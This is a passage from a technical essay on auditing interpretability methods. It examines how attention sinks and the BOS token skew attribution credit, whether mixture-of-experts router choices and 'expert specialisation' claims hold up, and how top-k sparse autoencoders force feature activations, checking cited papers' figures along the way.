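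If $z$ were a weighted sum of the inputs with fixed weights, these credits would add up to $z$ exactly. In a transformer they generally don't, because softmax and several other parts are nonlinear. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gets closer to an exact sum by holding some of those parts fixed. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version that treats the attention weights and the standard deviations in the normalisation layers as constants. It also proves that multiplying activations by gradients in a suitably modified model gives the same credits as passing relevance back layer by layer.

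With the softmax frozen, the credit that token $j$ gets through one head at token $i$ is

$$R_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\langle \tilde v_j, g_i\rangle,$$

where $\tilde v_j$ is the value vector after the output matrix and $g_i$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the head's output. The attention weight goes straight into the result as a multiplier.

A short value vector reduces the sink's credit but may not reduce its share of the head's total. In the head with ten keys, the sink has 0.98 of the weight and a value vector of length 0.05, while the other nine value vectors have length 1. If all ten point along a gradient of length 1, the sink's credit is 0.049 and the other nine tokens get 0.022 between them. The sink therefore receives 69 percent of the head's credit, even though the head's output is close to zero.

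Small shares also add up over layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token supplied about 14 percent of the attention layers' output on average. If attention made up a tenth of each token's updated vector, 1.4 percent of the remaining credit would move to the first token in each layer, giving it 36 percent after 32 layers. This calculation ignores the feed-forward networks and negative credit, so it shows only that the first token can receive a large share of the credit without contributing much in any one layer.

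Freezing the attention weights has another drawback. A head may attend to the sink because the text lacks whatever the head responds to. With the weights frozen, the attribution gives no word credit for causing or preventing that attention.

A variant called AttnLRP does trace the choice. It gives half of a head's relevance to the value vectors and half to the attention weights, then passes the second half back through the softmax to the scores. If $R_j$ is the relevance of weight $a_j$, the score $s_i$ receives

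$$s_i\Big(R_i - a_i\sum_j R_j\Big).$$

When one token has all the weight, AttnLRP gives every score zero credit, because a slight change in the scores wouldn't move the weight. It can therefore miss a choice that the model's output depends on. Adding the same constant to every score can also shift credit from one token to another, even though the attention weights stay the same.

Arras and colleagues note that this step doesn't preserve the total relevance. They compare softmax to a layer with a constant term because both can return non-zero outputs when all their inputs are zero. In the simplest case of this forced choice, all $n$ scores are zero and each gets a weight of $1/n$.

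### The whole output needs an owner

Sarpong and Commey call it *completeness* when attributions add up to the model's output minus its output on a reference input. In the frozen models, the reference is in effect an input of zeros, so the attributions have to add up to the entire logit.

Suppose a candidate word gets a logit of 5 on one text and about 4 on almost any text. Only about 1 point is specific to this text, but a complete attribution method has to distribute all 5 among tokens or internal parts. The other 4 are likely to go to the BOS token, since it is present in every text and most heads attend to it.

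An attribution method can assign part of the output to biases, the constant terms inside the network. Arras and colleagues point out that under LRP the amounts assigned to the input tokens add up to the logit only if all biases are zero. An auditor should report the amount assigned to the biases, since it isn't assigned to any token.

Completeness also conflicts with stability when contributions cancel. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traces credit with UNPACK, a method that limits how far cancellation can inflate it. Normally, a contribution $r_i$ gets the share $r_i / \sum_j r_j$. UNPACK keeps the denominator's magnitude at or above $0.8\sum_j |r_j|$. For the three-token head whose contributions were −1.19, 2.11 and 0.08, the denominator rises from 1.00 to 2.70, and the shares become −0.44, 0.78 and 0.03. These shares are less extreme, but they add up to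 only 0.37, so 63 percent of the head's credit is lost. The report should also state this loss.

### Two studies that met the BOS share

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system that groups a model's neurons by function and describes each group in words. The system uses gradients, with the softmax frozen, to compute how much of each neuron's activation comes from each input token. They sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each neuron, they chose the 20 examples that activated it most strongly in each direction, drawn from the first 128 tokens of each of 1,000 web documents.

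In the later layers, more than half of the attribution went to the BOS token. Arora and colleagues suspect that attention sinks are the cause, and they left the BOS token out of the input attributions in all their experiments. They found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. Removing the BOS share is unlikely to have produced that finding, since the BOS token is usually more than eight tokens away.

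They might want to exclude BOS because their grouping method compares neurons partly by the cosine between their attributions. Suppose two neurons each get 60 percent of their attribution from BOS and 8 percent from each of five words, with no words in common. Their cosine is 0.92 with BOS included and 0 without it.

The groups had causal effects. For example, setting one group to zero raised a prompt's success rate at eliciting harmful medical advice from 28 to 88 percent. But this doesn't test the choice to exclude the BOS share, because the paper doesn't compare these groups with groups formed with the share included.

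Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, kept the BOS share and measured it. They used AttnLRP to explain why a model chose a wrong token over a correct alternative, attributing the difference between the two tokens' logits. This contrast cancels anything that raises both logits equally. For this analysis they mainly used Qwen3-0.6B, with failures from tests of instruction following, mathematics and coding. They accepted an alternative only if substituting it put the model back on a correct path, which excluded most failures.

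That left 57 cases, of which 23 had no clear explanation in the input heatmap. For these 23, they split the credit of the final token's vector at each layer into credit from BOS, credit from other tokens ($OC$) and a remainder that they call self bias ($SB$). With bars for averages over layers, their BOS fraction is

$$\frac{|\overline{BOS}|}{\overline{SB} + \overline{OC}}.$$

The ratio of the BOS token's credit to the other tokens' combined credit, taken as an absolute value, rose from about 0.15 in the early layers to between 0.27 and 0.36 later on. If the BOS credit is positive, these ratios correspond to about 13 percent and 21 to 26 percent of the total credit, which includes BOS. The absolute value does not show whether the BOS token supported or opposed the wrong answer.

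One mathematics problem, on which they ran four model sizes, shows why the sign and the scale matter.

| Average over layers | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BOS credit | −0.145 | 0.100 | 0.086 | 0.041 |
| Credit from other tokens | 0.246 | −0.294 | −0.147 | −0.074 |
| BOS relative to other tokens, ignoring sign | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Tan and colleagues conclude from the shrinking BOS credit that larger models rely less on the sink. But the credit from other tokens also shrank, and the ratio in the last row is nearly the same for the smallest and largest models. The printed parts also don't add up to the printed totals. For the 0.6B model, they sum to 0.219, but the total is 0.693. The example is therefore weak evidence for an effect of model size.

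The BOS fraction didn't help sort the failures either. With the 23 cases grouped by how credit built up across the layers, the fraction varied almost nine times as much within groups as between them.

### Deleting, reporting or subtracting the share

An auditor can delete the BOS share, report it separately, or measure the attribution against a different baseline. Deleting it is easiest, but auditors usually then rescale the remaining shares. Suppose 60 percent of the credit is on BOS and 8 percent is on each of five words. After rescaling, each word has 20 percent. If the logit is 5, each word contributes 0.4, but a reader of the rescaled map would infer 1.0. A text with 10 percent on BOS and 18 percent on each word would give the same map.

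Heatmaps can hide this rescaling. Tan and colleagues scaled their heatmaps by dividing by the largest value among the non-special tokens, so the word with that value always gets the full colour.

Rescaling also assumes that the other tokens would divide the BOS share in proportion to the shares they already have. When the change to the BOS token in *BOS Summary* reduced the attention it received, most of the released attention went to the image in the Gemma models, but to the question and the instructions in Qwen3-VL. These are attention weights, not attributions, but they show that the proportional assumption can fail.

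A deletion that is harmless in one model can also be harmful in another with similar attention maps. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* found that in models whose layers all attend to the full input, image sinks took 29 to 77 percent of the attention on the image but supplied only 3 to 16 percent of the output vector's length. In Gemma-4, some layers attend only to nearby tokens and can't reach the sink in the text. The image sinks there had value vectors of ordinary size, and the model depended on them.

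Reporting the BOS share on a separate line avoids the inflation. The words stay at 8 percent each, and the reader can see that 60 percent of the output isn't attributed to any word. But this line doesn't show whether the BOS credit is the same on every text. The credit can vary because the attention weights on the BOS token and the gradients that reach it change from text to text, even though the token's own vector hardly changes.

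To find out, the auditor can run the network on a matched text without the content in question and subtract its credits from those of the original. The table shows two possible results for one original text with a logit of 5.

| | Original text | Control A | Original minus A | Control B | Original minus B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BOS | 3.00 | 2.90 | 0.10 (6%) | 1.00 | 2.00 (54%) |
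| Each of five words | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.34 (19%) | 0.06 | 0.34 (9%) |
| Total | 5.00 | 3.20 | 1.80 | 1.30 | 3.70 |

With control A, nearly all the BOS credit is constant, and the words account for most of the change. With control B, more than half of the change comes through the BOS token. This may mean that the heads' use of the sink has changed, which the auditor should investigate. Deleting the BOS share would hide this evidence.

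The best evidence for this approach comes from internal components rather than the BOS token. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts that mention two people and then repeat one name, leaving the model to supply the other. They compared these with control prompts in which no name repeats. Earlier experiments had identified the attention heads that do this task. Those in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the traced sources 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control prompts. Components in the first layer received high credit on both kinds of prompt, as a constant would.

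The result depends on the control text. Sarpong and Commey list several common choices of control, including zeros, the average input, a random training example and a paraphrase, and the attribution measures something different with each. Sometimes no suitable control exists. For example, Chen and colleagues couldn't make the same comparison for a task where the model must continue a sentence with a larger number.

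### Whether the credits match ablations

Arras and colleagues tested attributions on about 29,000 sentences in which a model must choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. They counted how often the verb's subject was among the two tokens with the most credit. ALTI-Logit, the first method in the table, freezes the attention weights and doesn't trace credit back through the feed-forward networks.

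| Method | Attention weights | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALTI-Logit | frozen | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| LRP | frozen | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | traced | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |

A random ranking scores about 0.28 on the GPT-2 models and 0.24 on the Llama models. Tracing the attention weights worked better than freezing them in Llama but slightly worse in GPT-2, and Arras and colleagues couldn't explain why. Sinks may be part of the reason. In their example heatmaps for Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit also gave high importance to the beginning-of-text token, which can take one of the two places. Rescoring the attributions without that token would show how much of the gap it causes. The test also assumes that the model uses the grammatical subject, which only an ablation can confirm.

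Chen and colleagues tested attributions by zeroing input tokens one after another in 300 sentences, once starting with the highest credit and once with the lowest, and measuring the gap between the two curves of the target's probability. The gap was 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.066 for AttnLRP, 0.049 for a version of LRP with frozen attention weights, and −0.001 for a random ranking. A fourth method reached 0.084 even though its scores don't depend on which output token it is explaining. A method can therefore do well on this test without explaining why the model preferred one answer to another.

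Tan and colleagues masked the highest-ranked tokens in 60 failures until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took 1.7 tokens on average with AttnLRP, 2.0 with frozen attention weights and 3.7 with plain gradients, so freezing the weights was only slightly worse than AttnLRP here. The model didn't have to give the right answer afterwards, so masking that merely disrupted the model also counted as a success.

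None of these comparisons reports scores both with and without the BOS token. They also couldn't detect the inflation from 8 to 20 percent, because they use only the order of the tokens, which doesn't change when every word's score is multiplied by the same factor. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing random parts of the prompt, which has the same limitation. Their method avoids the BOS problem differently, by scoring only chosen parts of the prompt and not requiring the scores to add up to the output.

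An auditor can test the amounts by comparing each word's credit with the measured fall in the logit when that word is removed. In the example with 60 percent on BOS, the original attribution predicts a fall of 0.4, and the rescaled one predicts 1.0. Neither prediction has to be exact, because the heads redistribute their attention when a word is removed. If the measured falls over many words and texts are consistently closer to 0.4, the rescaled attribution overstates what the words contributed.

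## Checking which expert choices matter in mixture-of-experts models

Many recent language models contain another forced selector, the *mixture-of-experts* layer. It replaces the feed-forward network that follows attention with many smaller networks, called *experts*, and a small layer called the *router* picks a fixed number of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 48 layers of 128 experts and runs 8 in each layer, so it makes 384 picks for every token, including commas. Because the router has to pick experts for every token, sending a token to an expert that often handles chemistry is not enough to show that the model was drawing on chemistry.

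### A fixed number of experts for every token

For a token with internal vector $x$, the router computes one score per expert, keeps the $k$ highest and mixes the outputs of those experts:

$$s = W_r x + b_r, \qquad S = \mathrm{TopK}(s, k), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i E_i(x).$$

Exactly $k$ experts run, however low their scores are. Their gate weights $g_i$ are commonly rescaled to add up to one, however little of the router's total probability they had. The rescaled weights are $g_i = p_i / \sum_{j \in S} p_j$, where $p_i$ is expert $i$'s probability from a softmax over all experts and $S$ is the set of selected experts. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) note in *The Expert Strikes Back* that the weights can also come directly from the softmax over all experts, in which case the selected experts' weights can add up to less than one.

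The table shows two invented tokens in a layer with 128 experts, of which 8 run.

| Rank of expert | Token A: probability | Gate weight | Token B: probability | Gate weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.190 | 0.20 |
| 2 and 3, each | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.152 | 0.16 |
| 4 and 5, each | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.114 | 0.12 |
| 6 to 8, each | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.076 | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.950 | 1.00 |

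Tokens A and B have identical gate weights, although the selected experts had 95 percent of the probability for token B and only 25 percent for token A. The router did favor token A's top expert, giving it a probability of 0.05, more than six times an even share of 1/128. But the gate weight of 0.20 makes that expert look much more strongly favored than it was. Suppose the ninth expert for token A had a probability of 0.019, just below the eighth's 0.02. The eighth would still get a gate weight of 0.08, while the ninth wouldn't run.

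Training also pushes tokens towards experts for reasons unrelated to their content. Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others undertrained. Developers therefore usually add a *load-balancing loss*. A widely used version is

$$R = \lambda N \sum_i f_i\, \bar p_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of picks in a batch that went to expert $i$, $\bar p_i$ is its average router probability, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, work out how this loss changes the scores. For one token in a batch of $T$, the gradient for expert $i$'s score is

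$$\frac{\lambda N}{T}\, p_i \Big(f_i - \sum_j p_j f_j\Big).$$

Training lowers expert $i$'s score if the expert is busier than the average, weighted by the router's probabilities for this token, and raises it if the expert is less busy. The expression doesn't include the expert's output or the model's error.

Balancing tokens across experts may split a single subject among many of them. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that a small training batch contains few subjects, so spreading its tokens evenly splits each subject up. The argument is weaker for OLMoE-1B-7B, one of the two models they study, because its batches of four million tokens must contain many documents.

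Whether a minimum score gives the router a null option depends on what happens when too few experts reach it. *ERMoE* (Cheng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents an image model whose router runs the two highest-scoring experts among those scoring at least 0.5. If fewer than two qualify, the router fills the empty places with the highest-scoring experts that failed. As described, this rule always selects the same two experts that the router would select without a threshold. Some other models include experts that do no computation, which gives the router a real null option.

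### Weakly chosen experts

Lasy and colleagues measure how firmly the router picked an expert with a *routing margin*,

$$m_i = s_i - \tau_i,$$

where $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among all the other experts. For a selected expert, this is the selection margin over the best rejected one. Differences between scores are logarithms of probability ratios, so the eighth expert for token A has a margin of $\ln(0.020/0.019) \approx 0.05$. The three experts tied at 0.02 all have this margin, and together they supply 24 percent of the mix. If the ninth expert for token B had a probability of 0.005, the equivalent three experts would have margins of 2.7.

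The layer's *tail mass* for a token is the total gate weight on experts with small margins. With a margin cutoff of 0.1, it is 0.24 for token A and zero for token B, a difference that can't be seen from the gate weights alone.

The probabilities that real routers assign to experts have long, flat tails. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail*, ranked the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B by router probability for each token and averaged over tokens and layers. The average probability fell by more than 3.9 percentage points from rank 1 to rank 5, but by less than 1.5 points from rank 5 to rank 32. The router selects the top 8 experts, so its cutoff is in the flat part. Since these are averages, individual tokens may have steeper tails.

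Chen and colleagues also tested models running only half the usual number of experts. In five models, accuracy hardly changed when the model always chose the most probable next token. But when two of the models sampled 64 answers per problem, running slightly more than half the usual number of experts made them noticeably less likely to get at least one answer right. The weaker experts therefore affect the output, although testing only one answer per problem would not reveal this.

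Filling the last places seems to matter more than which experts fill them. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the top five experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B and drew the other three at random from ranks 6 to 32, favouring those with higher scores. On 79 competition problems that the model already solved reliably, its success rate fell by 0.1 percentage points. With the random draws, the model also solved four of 13 problems that it had failed in all 32 earlier attempts. The sample is small, but it suggests that the standard choice of the last three isn't the best for every problem. An auditor explaining an answer that the model gives reliably has little reason to name the sixth, seventh or eighth expert.

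Some tokens are again affected much more than the average. In *Route Expert by Sequence, Not by Token*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut the number of experts OLMoE-1B-7B uses for each token from eight to six or four, then compared the probabilities of more than 10,000 tokens. The probabilities hardly changed for about 60 percent of tokens but changed sharply for roughly 10 to 15 percent. The sensitive tokens were mostly content words, and the insensitive ones were mostly numbers and function words. They use this to argue for sharing one budget of experts across a whole text. Their method lets the number of experts vary between tokens but still gives every token at least one.

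### Comparing the chosen experts with alternatives

Yoon and colleagues tested directly whether a router's choice is better than alternatives that use the same amount of compute. They call a set of $k$ experts a *route*.

1. They had a model solve mathematics problems and kept one verified correct solution for each.
2. For each token in a solution, they took the 32 experts with the highest scores in one layer. They added random noise to the scores and kept the top $k$, and repeated this to get 32 alternative routes.
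3. They substituted each alternative for the standard route at that token, recomputed the gate weights and ran the rest of the model unchanged.
4. They recorded the probability that each of the 33 routes gave to the token that actually came next in the solution.
5. They grouped tokens by the average probability under the 32 alternatives. They call a token confident if this average is above 0.9, ambiguous if it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and fragile if it is lower.

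These are the results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Probability under the standard route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability under the best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Gap in percentage points | 0.2 | 11.0 | 20.4 |
| Standard route is the best of 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

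On confident tokens, the model would have predicted nearly the same thing with other experts. An explanation that lists the last layer's experts for such a token therefore lists choices that hardly affected the prediction. Almost four in five tokens are of this kind. However, Yoon and colleagues changed only one layer at a time, and the alternative routes often shared some experts with the standard route.

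The 20.4-point gap on fragile tokens is harder to interpret, because one of the 33 routes must come out best even if they differ only by chance. If the router were no better or worse than its alternatives, and the 33 probabilities were independent normal draws with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest would be on average 2.08 standard deviations above the mean. That would produce an expected gap of about 21 points without any systematic misrouting. The contrast with confident tokens is also partly a ceiling effect, since a probability of 99.6 percent can't rise by more than 0.4 points.

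Ranks avoid this problem. If the standard route were just another random route, it would rank first 3.0 percent of the time, in the top five 15.2 percent and in the top ten 30.3 percent. The table compares these rates with the results for fragile tokens in the last layer of four models.

| Model | Gap (points) | First | Top five | Top ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | | 3.0% | 15.2% | 30.3% |
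| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20.4 | 0.8% | 10.5% | 36.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.8 | 1.8% | 23.7% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 24.9 | 0.6% | 5.1% | 26.2% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 20.8 | 6.4% | 27.8% | 59.0% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that routers are uninformative on fragile tokens. That fits DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose standard route did worse than chance on all three measures, but not OLMoE-1B-7B, whose standard route beat chance on all three. Yet OLMoE's gap is slightly larger than Qwen's, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to router quality.

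Qwen's standard route ranked first less often than chance but reached the top ten more often than chance, possibly because the highest-scoring experts give decent but ordinary results, while noisier routes produce both the best and the worst. The router did better earlier in the network. In Qwen's first and middle layers, the standard route reached the top five on 21.3 and 19.0 percent of fragile tokens, above the chance rate.

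Training gives a router little opportunity to learn about the alternatives. Yoon and colleagues show that, if $C$ is the model's error on a token, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\, \nabla_y C \cdot \big(E_j(x) - y\big) & \text{if } j \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An expert that doesn't run on a token gets no training signal from it, so the router can't learn from that token whether the expert would have done better. The load-balancing loss may make the expert run more often, but it doesn't indicate which tokens would benefit from that expert.

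To check whether the router can learn to choose better routes, they retrained only the last layer's router in Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B. On tokens with a high error, the training raised the scores of the best sampled route relative to the current one. They then tested the models with ordinary routing on 90 competition problems that weren't part of the training. For most numbers of attempts, both models became slightly more likely to solve a problem within that many attempts. This partly answers the objection that the best of 33 routes might have won only by luck, because learning to prefer lucky routes shouldn't help on new problems.

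The evidence is modest, though. The confidence bands account for variation between attempts at the same problem, but not for the choice of problems. Yoon and colleagues also did not compare their router with one trained in the usual way on the same correct solutions, so the preference for better routes may not be what helped. When they repeated the 33-route test on the original solutions, the gap on fragile tokens had grown from 19.2 to 21.9 points. The standard route came first 1.9 percent of the time, up from 0.6 percent, but still less often than chance.

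An auditor can use the 33-route test to find tokens where the choice of experts matters. The spread of probabilities across all the routes is more useful for this than the gap to the best route. A higher probability isn't necessarily better, because the next token in a correct solution may be just one of several good continuations.

### What experts specialise in

Even where the choice of expert matters, "the chemistry expert" explains it only if that expert specializes in chemistry. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that the same small group of experts, which they call the "Standing Committee", handles most of the processing in every subject.

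They sorted the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine domains and recorded the router's weights at the last token of each prompt. For each domain, they averaged these weights and listed the top $k$ experts. Experts on more than 80 percent of the lists were candidates for the committee, and they kept the candidates with the best combinations of high average rank and low variation between domains. The committees they report for nine layers of three models have two to five members and receive up to 70.5 percent of the router's weight.

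Each domain's list has $k$ experts whether or not the router clearly favored any experts there. That fixed length doesn't explain why the lists are so similar. For two domains, about 87 percent of the experts on at least one list were on both. With eight experts per list, that means they shared about 7.5, whereas two random lists of eight from 64 experts would share one on average.

A simpler explanation is that the last token may be the same for every subject, since multiple-choice prompts usually end with the same words, such as a request for the answer. If so, the lists partly show that the router treats the same token in the same way. Comparing tokens from the middle of the questions would better test whether chemistry and law use the same experts.

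The evidence that a few experts dominate is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues measure dominance with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all experts get equal weight and close to 1 when a few get nearly all of it. If a router always split its weight equally among the same $k$ of $E$ experts, the coefficient would be $1 - k/E$.

| Model | Experts that run | Gini under an equal split | Reported Gini |
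| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.906 | 0.921 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.938 | 0.947 |

The paper takes Qwen's higher value as a sign that larger pools of experts strengthen the dominance of a few, but an equal split produces nearly the same increase. The paper describes using the router's full probabilities, for which $1 - k/E$ has no special significance. Yet the values for all three models closely match $1 - k/E$, which suggests that the calculation counted only the selected experts.

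The committees' shares of the weight follow the same pattern. In a middle layer of Qwen, five members hold 67.0 percent, compared with the 62.5 percent that five of eight equally weighted experts would hold. Across the nine layers, the reported share ranges from 0.4 percentage points below an equal split to 13.4 above it. Membership also depends on $k$, the number of experts used per token. When Wang and colleagues ran OLMoE with six experts per token instead of eight, only 39 percent of the original members were still on the committee.

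They also removed the committee from one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and rescaled the remaining weights. Removing it from any of the three layers highlighted in the paper cut the share of correct answers from 39 percent to between 3 and 12 percent. These scores are well below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, and the model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions. The removal seems to have disrupted the model's ability to answer at all, which suggests the committee's role is structural.

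However, rescaling may have caused some of the damage. If a committee holds 70 percent of the weight, removing it multiplies the weights of the other experts by 3.3. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare removing the committee with removing random experts or other experts that the router selects as often. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the committee's experts are special.

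Lasy and colleagues reach a different conclusion, that each expert handles many unrelated topics. They decomposed the internal vectors of two models into features with a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each feature raises an expert's routing margin. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single topic, its features should fall into one cluster. If they were scattered at random over 50 clusters of equal size, they would occupy

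$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

clusters on average. The observed averages were 10.8 for OLMoE-1B-7B and 11.3 for GPT-OSS-20B. The experts' features are more closely related than a random set, but they cover far more than one topic.

This count has a forced choice of its own, because every expert gets 20 features even if only a few of them matter. Suppose nine features share one topic and the other eleven are scattered at random. The expected number of clusters is

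$$1 + 49\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{11}\right) \approx 10.8,$$

the same as the average for OLMoE. An expert with one main topic and some weak extra features could therefore look like one with many topics. Lasy and colleagues also assign each feature to only one expert, which may leave out features that several experts share. Weighting the features by their effect on the margin would help show how many topics really matter.

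Their second test is more convincing because it checks predictions. A language model wrote a description of when the router selects each expert, and another used it to judge 100 new text excerpts, of which 15 contained tokens sent to that expert. The score is F1, which combines the share of selections found with the share of positive judgements that were correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

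| Basis of the prediction | GPT-OSS-20B | OLMoE-1B-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Tokens most often sent to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Texts where the expert's output is largest | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp's features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

RouterInterp's descriptions were the most accurate, but on GPT-OSS-20B more than half of the positive judgements were still wrong. Some selections may have no explanation in the text, because the router had to fill its last places. The test counts these the same as firm choices. Scoring only selections with a large margin would show how much of the remaining error comes from the forced ones.

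The third row of the table is the method of Herbst and colleagues, who think that experts do have fairly specific jobs, such as closing brackets in mathematical formulas. They point out that a selected expert may still output a vector near zero, so they measure its contribution by the length of its weighted output,

$$g_i \,\|E_i(x)\|.$$

A language model then described each expert based on the 20 texts where this value was highest. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 in the paper's own test. That test used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so always answering yes would have scored 0.67.

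Herbst and colleagues also wrote sentences that should activate particular experts in OLMoE, and used sentences written for other experts as controls. The router consistently selected these experts on the matching sentences, which is better evidence than the other two results. In most matching sentences, the expert was among the eight in its layer that most increased the probability of an expected word, but only eight experts run, so any selected expert with a positive effect on that word is automatically in the top eight. The router didn't select the expert in 80 percent of the control cases, but it leaves out an average expert in this model 87.5 percent of the time.

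The two accounts may both be right, because Herbst and colleagues looked at the texts where an expert's output is largest, while Lasy and colleagues tried to explain every selection. An expert could serve one function when its output is large, and also be selected many other times when its output is small. An auditor can test this by checking whether the topics an expert is selected for become more uniform as its output gets larger.

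### Auditing one expert

When an explanation names one expert as a reason for a model's output at a particular token, four checks can show whether the expert belongs in that explanation.

1. Compute the routing margin, and report it with the raw router probability, not just the gate weight. Some models balance the load by adding a bias to the scores of underused experts. If the expert would miss the cutoff without this bias, the router picked it to even out the load.

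The auditor should also check whether the router would pick this expert for almost any token. In *Beyond Magnitude*, Xiros, Damianos and colleagues (2026) trained a router that scores each expert by how much better it matches the current token than an average token. Their router must still pick an expert when none matches better, but the same comparison works as a check on ordinary routers. The part of expert $i$'s score specific to the current token is $w_i \cdot (x - \bar x)$, where $w_i$ is the expert's row of $W_r$ and $\bar x$ is the average vector entering the layer. If this part is close to zero and the router would also select the expert for $\bar x$, the selection reveals little about the token.

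2. Measure the length of the expert's weighted output and compare it with the layer's whole output and with the residual stream. Since the layer's output is a weighted sum, the signed contribution weights used for attention also work here. They show whether the expert's output supports the total or cancels part of it.

3. Swap the expert for several of those just below the cutoff, one at a time, and measure the change in the output. The replacement should first take over the original gate weight, so that the other experts' weights stay the same. The auditor can then repeat the swaps with recomputed weights. The typical change across all the swaps is the figure to report, since the largest is bound to look impressive if there are enough of them. The same swaps on the other selected experts provide a baseline.

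If the swaps matter, the next step is to replace the expert's output with its average over other tokens. If the model's output then stays the same, the expert's role is structural. Experts with small margins also need testing as a group, because each may be replaceable on its own even if together they supply a large part of the mix.

4. Compare how often the router selects the expert in different domains. The auditor should use tokens from throughout the texts, match common words across domains, and count only selections above a minimum margin, so that a domain can have no experts on its list. Lasy and colleagues divide a domain's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. If code makes up 10 percent of the tokens but 20 percent of those sent to the expert, the ratio is 2.

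A ratio of 2 can easily arise by chance in a small sample. If the expert had no preference for code and received only 20 tokens, at least four would come from code about 13 percent of the time. Herbst and colleagues therefore compare each expert with a simulated one that receives the same number of tokens at random. The simulation should draw whole documents, because neighbouring tokens usually share a subject.

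The fourth check concerns the expert's general role, while the other three concern this particular token. An expert may handle code far more often than chance would predict and still be replaceable at this token. "Code expert" may then describe the expert fairly without explaining the output.

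## Checking sparse autoencoders that must activate a fixed number of features

A router's top-k rule is part of the model, but some tools for explaining models use the same rule. A *sparse autoencoder* represents one of a model's internal vectors as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. In the TopK design, the autoencoder selects $k$ features for every token. A feature can therefore appear in an explanation because the autoencoder had to select $k$ features, even if the model itself made no such selection.

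### Why k is a ceiling

The autoencoder has an encoder, which scores every feature in the dictionary, and a decoder, which adds up the directions of the selected features. For an internal vector $z$, it computes

$$a = W_{\text{enc}}\, z + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad S = \mathrm{TopK}(a, k), \qquad f_i = \begin{cases} \max(0, a_i) & \text{if } i \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \hat z = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

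where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Training brings the reconstruction $\hat z$ as close to $z$ as possible. A feature is active if $f_i > 0$.

The autoencoder applies the ReLU after selecting $k$ features, so fewer than $k$ may be active. Suppose the five highest scores are 3.0, 1.2, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.5. With $k = 2$, the first two features are active, and the third is inactive despite its positive score. With $k = 4$, the ReLU zeroes the fourth feature, so three are active. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that the $k$-th score is often negative when $k$ is large. An auditor can check for this by counting the active features on each token. If there are fewer than $k$, the quota excluded no feature with a positive score.

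The routing margin used for experts carries over to features as $m_i = a_i - a_{-i,(k)}$, where $a_{-i,(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other features. This margin can overstate how far an active feature's score must fall before it switches off, because the score must also stay positive. With $k = 4$, the third feature has a margin of $0.1 - (-0.5) = 0.6$, but it switches off if its score falls by 0.1. If the other scores stay the same, the actual distance is $a_i - \max(0,\, a_{-i,(k)})$.

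### Testing features with paraphrases

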